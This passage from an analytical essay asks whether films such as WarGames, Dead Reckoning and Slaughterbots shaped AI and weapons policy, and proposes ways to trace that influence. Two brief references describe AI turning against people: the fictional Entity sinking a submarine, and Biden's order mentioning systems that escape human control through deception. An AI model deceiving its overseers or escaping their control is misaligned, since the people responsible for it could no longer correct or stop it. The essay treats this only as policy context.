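This case is stronger than the case for *The Day After* because a chain of events links the film to the directive. Reagan asked about the film by name, a particular official had to find the answer, and the directive dealt with the problem Reagan had asked about. The government would probably have issued a similar directive anyway, given the NSA's interest in the subject, but perhaps later and with less attention from the president.

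*WarGames* mainly warns against letting a computer decide when to launch nuclear missiles, but the directive was about keeping intruders out of computer systems.

### Biden, the Entity and the 2023 order

Biden watched *Dead Reckoning* one weekend at Camp David with Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff. Within minutes of the film's start, an AI called the Entity sinks a submarine. Reed said that if the president hadn't already been concerned about AI, the film would have given him plenty more to worry about. The Associated Press published Reed's account on 30 October 2023, the day Biden signed a long executive order on AI.

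The order told companies to report their safety tests to the government if they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the level at which the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would forbid training. Its definition of the models that the government should watch recalls the Entity, because it mentions systems that might escape human control through deception. But AI researchers had worried about this long before the film came out, and most of the order concerns matters that the film doesn't address, such as discrimination, privacy and jobs.

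The dates also weaken the case for the film's influence. Biden had joined a meeting with AI company leaders in May, before the film opened in America on 12 July. On 21 July, the White House announced voluntary safety promises from seven AI companies and said it was already developing an executive order. Reed himself listed other things that had made an impression on Biden, including fake images of him and his dog, and software that could copy voices.

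Reed was in the room, which makes him a good witness to Biden's reaction. But he was talking to reporters on the day Biden signed the order, and a story about Tom Cruise was bound to get it more attention. He didn't claim that the film had changed any of the order's text.

Whatever the film contributed didn't last long. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

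### *Slaughterbots* at the United Nations

*Slaughterbots*, by contrast, directly reached people working on the policy it was about. Campaigners screened it in Geneva in November 2017, during the first meeting of a group of government experts on autonomous weapons. The group works under a United Nations convention that restricts certain conventional weapons.

The chair, the Indian ambassador Amandeep Gill, told reporters that week that robots were not taking over the world and that people should be careful not to dramatise the issue.

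*Slaughterbots* can't have started the talks. Governments had discussed autonomous weapons informally in Geneva since 2014, and they decided in December 2016 to set up the expert group. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of charities and other groups, had been lobbying them since 2013. Support for a ban rose steadily, but the rise began before the film came out. By the campaign's count, 19 countries supported a ban at the end of 2016, 22 after the November 2017 meeting and 30 by 2020.

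In 2019 the countries agreed on eleven non-binding guiding principles. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a treaty, and Russia and the United States have both resisted one. Supporters of new rules also went to the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons and three voted against. A year later the United States joined Russia in opposing a similar resolution.

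At the start of 2026, there was still no treaty. The expert group had a draft of what one might contain, and its mandate required it to report to a conference of the convention's members that November. Even a successful report would only have given the members a basis for negotiating a treaty.

The seven-minute film *Slaughterbots* reached the right people and millions of others online, but it couldn't change the voting rules or persuade a military power that it would be safer without the weapons. *The AI Doc* would face a similar problem even if every diplomat in Geneva watched it.

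### Has *The AI Doc* reached policymakers?

The people behind *The AI Doc* have *The Day After* in mind. Raskin said on the Center for Humane Technology's podcast that he and Tristan Harris had been saying for years that AI needed its own *Day After*. Harris acknowledged that the 1983 film had not solved the problem on its own, but he thought it had helped Reagan understand what his decisions meant for people, and he hoped *The AI Doc* would have a similar effect.

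Harris also mentioned that he had recently watched *The AI Doc* with "a very influential person", but he didn't say who it was or whether the person worked in government. The podcast came out in the week of the film's release, so it doesn't cover later viewings. To compare this viewing with Reagan's or Biden's, you would need at least a name, a date and something the person said or did as a result.

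*The AI Doc* called for governments to negotiate, and six months after it opened the United States and China had agreed to regular talks on AI. The timing doesn't show that the film influenced governments, as *The Day After* is usually said to have done, because a good deal else happened in between, including the break-in at Hugging Face. Yassamin Ansari's call in November for a ban on superintelligence was a response to the essay by Meta's Alexandr Wang.

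### Do shared stories limit what governments consider?

People absorb hundreds of stories about AI over a lifetime, and these could affect which policies seem reasonable long before an official starts drafting one. Looking for an official who watched a film and then signed a policy may therefore be the wrong way to find the influence of films. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) makes a similar argument about AI risk. It borrows the idea of a "sociotechnical imaginary" from Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and politics. The term means a picture of a desirable future that many people share and express in public and that institutions have adopted.

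Oldenburg and Papyshev chose one manifesto for each of three groups, which match the documentaries' extinction-risk advocates, technology optimists and present-harm critics. For each text, they asked what future it describes, who wins and loses, what role it gives to science, and how far people can still change course.

| Group | Text | Expected future | Who should act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction-risk advocates | MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) | Superintelligence wipes out humanity | Governments together, with a global "off switch" |
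| Technology optimists | *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), by the investor Marc Andreessen | Technology and free markets bring abundance | Entrepreneurs, with little regulation |
| Present-harm critics | The research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute, or DAIR (2022) | AI deepens existing inequality | The communities affected, who may refuse the technology |

Their main criticism is that all three are deterministic. Each presents the future as more or less fixed unless people adopt the author's remedy, which makes other remedies look pointless. If the only choice is between extinction and an off switch, for example, a better system for handling complaints about AI hardly seems worth discussing.

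Oldenburg and Papyshev would rather have governments try rules on a small scale, watch what happens and revise them. They point to South Korea's response to Covid, which officials kept adjusting as new evidence came in. They also want more attention to harms that have already happened, with proper ways for people to complain and get compensation.

The criticism fits Andreessen best, since he treats nearly every restriction as an attack on progress. It fits MIRI less well, because MIRI's prediction is conditional, like a warning that a car will hit a wall unless the driver brakes. MIRI may be wrong about the danger, but that is a dispute about evidence, and calling the prediction deterministic doesn't settle it.

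MIRI's objection to Altman's gradual releases, that the first serious failure might be the last, also applies to trial and error. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge this difference from nuclear power, where regulators could learn from accidents such as Three Mile Island. They reply that most AI failures today are small and visible, so governments can improve the rules before the risks get that high. They leave open whether the comparison with nuclear power holds.

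They look for the same determinism in laws and government strategies. They point to the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in Biden's order, which treats more computing power as more dangerous. They describe the order Trump signed three days after revoking Biden's as closer to the technology optimists, because it presents AI as a race in which America must "act decisively to retain global leadership".

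The two orders do differ, which suggests that governments with different pictures of AI choose different rules. But the threshold is a poor example of fixed thinking, since Biden's order told the Commerce Department to keep updating it. A resemblance between a manifesto and a law doesn't show that one led to the other. Officials may have chosen computing power simply because it is easy to measure.

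Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that it is unclear how such ideas reach policymakers, whether through lobbying, the media or some other route, and suggest that researchers interview the people involved. Their three texts are manifestos, not films, and one text can't represent everything a group believes. So the theory offers a plausible account of how popular stories might affect policy, but no evidence that a film has done so.

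### How to tell influence from coincidence

The most useful evidence would be successive drafts of the same policy. If Biden's staff added the passage about AI escaping human control in the week after he watched *Dead Reckoning*, that would be a good sign that the film mattered. The film can't be the reason it was included if it was already in a draft from June. People can start requesting records from Biden's White House under American law in January 2030, though some may stay closed for longer.

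Notes made at the time are better evidence of a film's influence than memoirs, because officials looking back may credit a film when it makes a better story than committee work. But the notes show an effect on policy only if they record what the film changed. Reagan's diary is excellent evidence that *The Day After* upset him, but it is also the best evidence that he meant to keep his policy.

A policy is easier to trace to a film when it contains something that is unlikely to have come from anywhere else. Reagan's question to Vessey can be traced to a film because he had just described its plot, whereas a rule against dangerous AI could have many sources.

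Comparing governments would help too. Other governments were writing rules for AI in 2023, and the G7 group of rich countries published a code of conduct for AI developers on the day Biden signed his order. If governments act at about the same time whether or not their leaders have seen a certain film, the film probably wasn't the cause. To study the slower influence of shared stories, researchers could compare a law's drafts with what different groups told lawmakers. Onur Bakiner did part of this in a 2023 study of 302 responses to the European Union's draft AI Act, and found that the groups often disagreed with lawmakers about what AI is and how to regulate it.

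A randomized trial like the one suggested for the public could also test whether *The AI Doc* influences lawmakers. The film's supporters could list several hundred state legislators and invite only a random half to a screening. A year later, anyone could look up which legislators had sponsored a bill on AI, asked about AI in a hearing or called for talks with China. To avoid self-selection, researchers would have to compare everyone invited, including those who didn't attend, with everyone not invited.
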